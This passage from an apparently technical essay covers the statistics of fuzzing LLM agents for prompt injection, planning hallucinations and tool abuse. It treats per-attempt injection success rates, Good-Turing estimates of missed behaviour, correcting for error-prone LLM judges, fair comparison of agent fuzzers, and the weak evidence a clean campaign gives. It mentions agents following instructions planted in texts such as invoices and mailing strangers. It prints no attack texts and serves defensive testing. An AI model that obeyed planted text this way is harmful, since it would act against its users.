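Zhang and colleagues' 70.7% for *VeriGrey* on GPT-4.1 also counts an injection task as a success if any run in the campaign succeeds at it. If each campaign had spread its 100 runs evenly over an average of 8.7 injection tasks, a constant 10% chance of success per run would have produced about the same figure. The real chance was not constant, because the fuzzer rewrites its texts during the campaign, but 10% is probably a better guide than 70.7% to how likely a single text is to succeed.

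Converting a success rate for one attempt into a rate over many attempts requires knowing how independent the attempts are. Two agents could both fail on 1% of attempts, the first because it has a 1% chance of following any planted text, and the second because it always follows one text in 100 and never follows the others. If an attacker sends a single text 100 times, the first agent has a 63% chance of following it at least once, and the second has a 1% chance. Real models seem to fall between these two cases. Claude Opus 5's reported rate is 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15 attempts. Independent attempts would give 3.0% over 15, which suggests that the successes cluster in certain scenarios.

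### Estimating what the campaign has missed

A tester may also want to know how much of the agent's behaviour the campaign has not yet reached. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest and estimating how many species are missing from the collection. In fuzzing, a species is a kind of behaviour, such as a path through the code or, for an agent, a sequence of tool calls.

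The Good-Turing estimate relies on the species that appeared exactly once:

chance that the next run shows a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / runs

If 12 tool-call sequences appeared exactly once in 100 runs of the office assistant, the next run has about a 12% chance of showing a new one. This is because a run picked at random from the 100 has a 12% chance of having a sequence that none of the other 99 has, and that sequence would have been new if the run had come last.

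Böhme tried this with AFL fuzzing an image library. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The next input therefore had about a seven in a million chance of taking a new path. After a day, the chance was below one in a million. AFL's display shows only the time since the last new path, which is a poor substitute because it can change by a factor of 10,000 within a minute.

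The estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next run reveals a new kind of failure, provided that each new kind of failure counts as a new species. Defining species by tool names alone doesn't ensure this, because the names don't show, for example, who received an email. In the AFL example, Böhme defines a species as a path plus whether the program crashed. An agent tester can likewise pair each tool sequence with the oracle's verdict.

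The formula fails if one run can contain many species, as it would if the tester counted transitions between tools instead of whole sequences. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose 100th run enters a rarely visited region and covers about 1,000 new pieces of code. The formula then estimates a chance of 1,021 / 100, or more than 1,000%. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one species seen in no other run. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the original formula's.

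Both versions assume that the fuzzer draws every input in the same way, but a grey-box fuzzer doesn't. When it keeps a new seed, it generates more inputs like that seed, so discoveries near it become more likely. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in grey-box campaigns. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low.

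Böhme's AFL example may show the same bias. After one day, AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could ever reach, according to a related estimate. That implies a total of about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

Estimators exist for grey-box campaigns, but they are still rough. In 24-hour campaigns that Lee and Böhme ran on the same eight programs, one estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two, including their own, were too high by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. A high estimate wastes testing time, but a low one could lead a tester to stop too early.

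An agent tester could avoid much of the problem by splitting the budget into two parts. In the first, the fuzzer would adapt freely. In the second, the tester would freeze the seeds and the mutator, draw new texts at random, and apply the Good-Turing estimate only to those runs. The result would hold only for texts that the frozen fuzzer can generate.

### When the oracle is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the oracle's verdicts are correct. Checks of a mailbox or database are usually correct, at least for the property they cover, but many testers use a language model as the judge.

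Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs. In 1,000 runs, the judge catches nine of the ten failures but also flags about 50 of the 990 sound runs, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If the agent failed in 10% of runs, about 67% of the alarms would be correct. A judge that did well on a benchmark full of failures may therefore be of little use on an agent that rarely fails.

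The judge also distorts the failure rate. It flags 5.85% of the runs, nearly six times the true share. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of agents that handle transactions, argues for this kind of correction. It recommends using a judge's measured rate of missed errors to adjust the reported quality, rather than only listing the rate beside it. When failures are rare, though, the corrected figure is sensitive to small changes in the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 0.4%.

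Recent measurements suggest that many judges are worse than the one in this example. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares judges of web agents with human reviewers. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. Rule-based checks were more precise but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. A planning test that used such a judge would miss failures, and one that used such rules would report many successful runs as failures.

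Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how a judge can appear to detect faults that are absent from its input. He took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each, which produced 400 runs with exact labels. A judge model with 14 billion parameters then read only the user's request and the final reply. Four of the fault types left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of them. Its input was identical to that from the clean run, so these figures measure how often it flags clean runs.

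Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its rate on the altered runs. The judge flagged 84% of the runs with faults that spoiled the outcome, only 39 points more than its rate on the originals. It flagged 45% of the runs with faults that left the outcome intact, a difference of about five points. The judge might have done better with the full trace, but the method works for any judge. A tester can take a few dozen clean traces of the office assistant, change one recipient or amount in each, and compare how often the judge flags the two versions.

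A judge that sees the trace can still miss the fault. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three biases to test for: a preference for longer traces, a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist, and a failure to notice wrong argument values. Ordinary code can check exactly whether a tool exists and can often check argument values, so there is little reason to leave those checks to a model.

Adding more judges may not help if they all make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares five judging methods with human labels on 931 runs of phone agents, and identifies cases that at least four of the five got wrong, so a majority vote would get them wrong too. Agreement is more useful when each judge gathers its own evidence, as in the four sessions that Long and colleagues required for each framework bug.

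### Comparing two fuzzers

Researchers on conventional fuzzing have already made most of the mistakes that agent testers now risk. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 papers and found problems in every one. They then ran AFL and its variant AFLFast to see how much these problems matter. On one utility, a single run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast about 800. Comparing only those runs would have wrongly ranked AFL higher, since the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

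The choice of seeds mattered as much. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in that utility when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid file, about the same as AFL's 23. Agent fuzzers depend even more on their seeds, since the starting texts of AgentVigil, AgentFuzz and TrustProbe accounted for most of their findings. A comparison between two agent fuzzers should therefore give both the same seeds and include a baseline that spends the whole budget rerunning those seeds unchanged.

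Six years later, many papers still ignored this advice. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences. Of these, 63% used no statistical test, 55% ran fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and 23% left out a relevant competitor or the tool they had built on.

Too few campaigns can make a statistical test useless. The Mann-Whitney test, a common choice, uses only the ranks of the results. If two equally good fuzzers each run three campaigns, the six results can fall into 20 equally likely arrangements, and in two of them all of one fuzzer's results beat all of the other's. This happens by chance 10% of the time, so no result from three campaigns each can reach the usual 5% threshold. With four campaigns each, the probability falls to 2.9%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), a framework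 for comparing conventional fuzzers, uses 30 campaigns of 24 hours by default.

Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign per user task for each fuzzer and model. The 97 tasks provide some repetition, so one or two lucky campaigns couldn't explain a 33-point difference, but the result for any single task could easily be luck. Repeating every campaign ten times would take up to 582,000 agent runs, or roughly $17,000 at three cents a run. A company could afford that more easily than most university groups.

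Equal budgets are hard to define for agents. The unfair comparisons that Schloegel and colleagues found include four that gave the new fuzzer extra preparation time and one that gave each fuzzer the same number of executions, which favours slow tools. A budget of 100 agent runs has a similar weakness because it doesn't count the model calls that rewrite the texts. The fairest budget would probably be a sum of money that covers the agent, the mutator, the judge and any analysis beforehand.

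A strong baseline is usually the best existing tool with its original seeds and settings, not a simpler substitute like the one in *VeriGrey*'s comparison. Schloegel and colleagues also repeat earlier advice to tune a fuzzer on one set of programs and evaluate it on another. For agents, the second set should contain unseen user tasks. If the claim is about agents in general, the evaluation should also include unseen models, because AgentVigil's prompts worked on new tasks but did poorly on Claude.

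The final count should be of distinct faults, not failing inputs. Klees and colleagues found that nine repairs to a program stopped all 57,142 inputs that AFL had classed as unique crashes from crashing it. An agent tester can count tool flaws the same way, by repairing one and rerunning every failing request. Failures in the model's own behaviour are harder to sort this way, because retraining changes many responses at once.

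CVE counts are no substitute, though several agent fuzzers report them. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs that fuzzing papers had claimed. Developers had acknowledged or fixed 43% and ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. Most of the rest were still not public.

### Fuzzing results as evidence of safety

A failure that a tester can reproduce and confirm proves that the agent can fail. It is much harder to draw conclusions from a campaign that finds no failures. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme cites a stronger argument by Hamlet and Taylor, that a tester who has found no bugs cannot claim any degree of confidence that none exist, however long the fuzzer ran.

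Böhme disagrees and argues that a tester can estimate the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, and that this chance falls as the campaign continues. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the use of such an estimate in a security assessment to attackers whose resources are similar to or fewer than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient.

That condition is often plausible for an image library, because the attacker may well use the same public fuzzer. It is less plausible for an agent, because an attacker can write texts by hand, practise for longer, or use a better model. The attacker model made a large difference in the TAP tests on AgentDojo, so a campaign that found nothing with the smaller model would have been poor evidence about attackers who had the larger one. The provider may also change the agent's model after the campaign, in which case even the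 original estimate no longer applies.

A clean or nearly clean campaign is still useful for comparing two versions of an agent, if the fuzzer runs a new search on each version. It also gives a rough idea of how much work an attack takes. If a strong fuzzer needs 10,000 runs to find one working injection where it used to need 50, most attackers will have a harder time too.

I think the evidence is most useful for planning hallucinations, because nobody is choosing the inputs to make the agent fail. If the tester draws tasks at random from those that users set, the bounds from repeat runs roughly hold for real use. For indirect prompt injection, the bounds apply only to the fuzzer's own attacks. For tool abuse, a restriction in the code, such as denying `run_script` network access, is better evidence than any number of clean runs, and fuzzing can then check that the restriction works.

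For the office assistant, a tester might draw 299 of last month's requests at random and check every recipient in the sent mail. If no run sent mail to a stranger, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the assistant sends mail to strangers in at most 1% of such runs. The claim would no longer hold once a supplier began planting instructions in the invoices.
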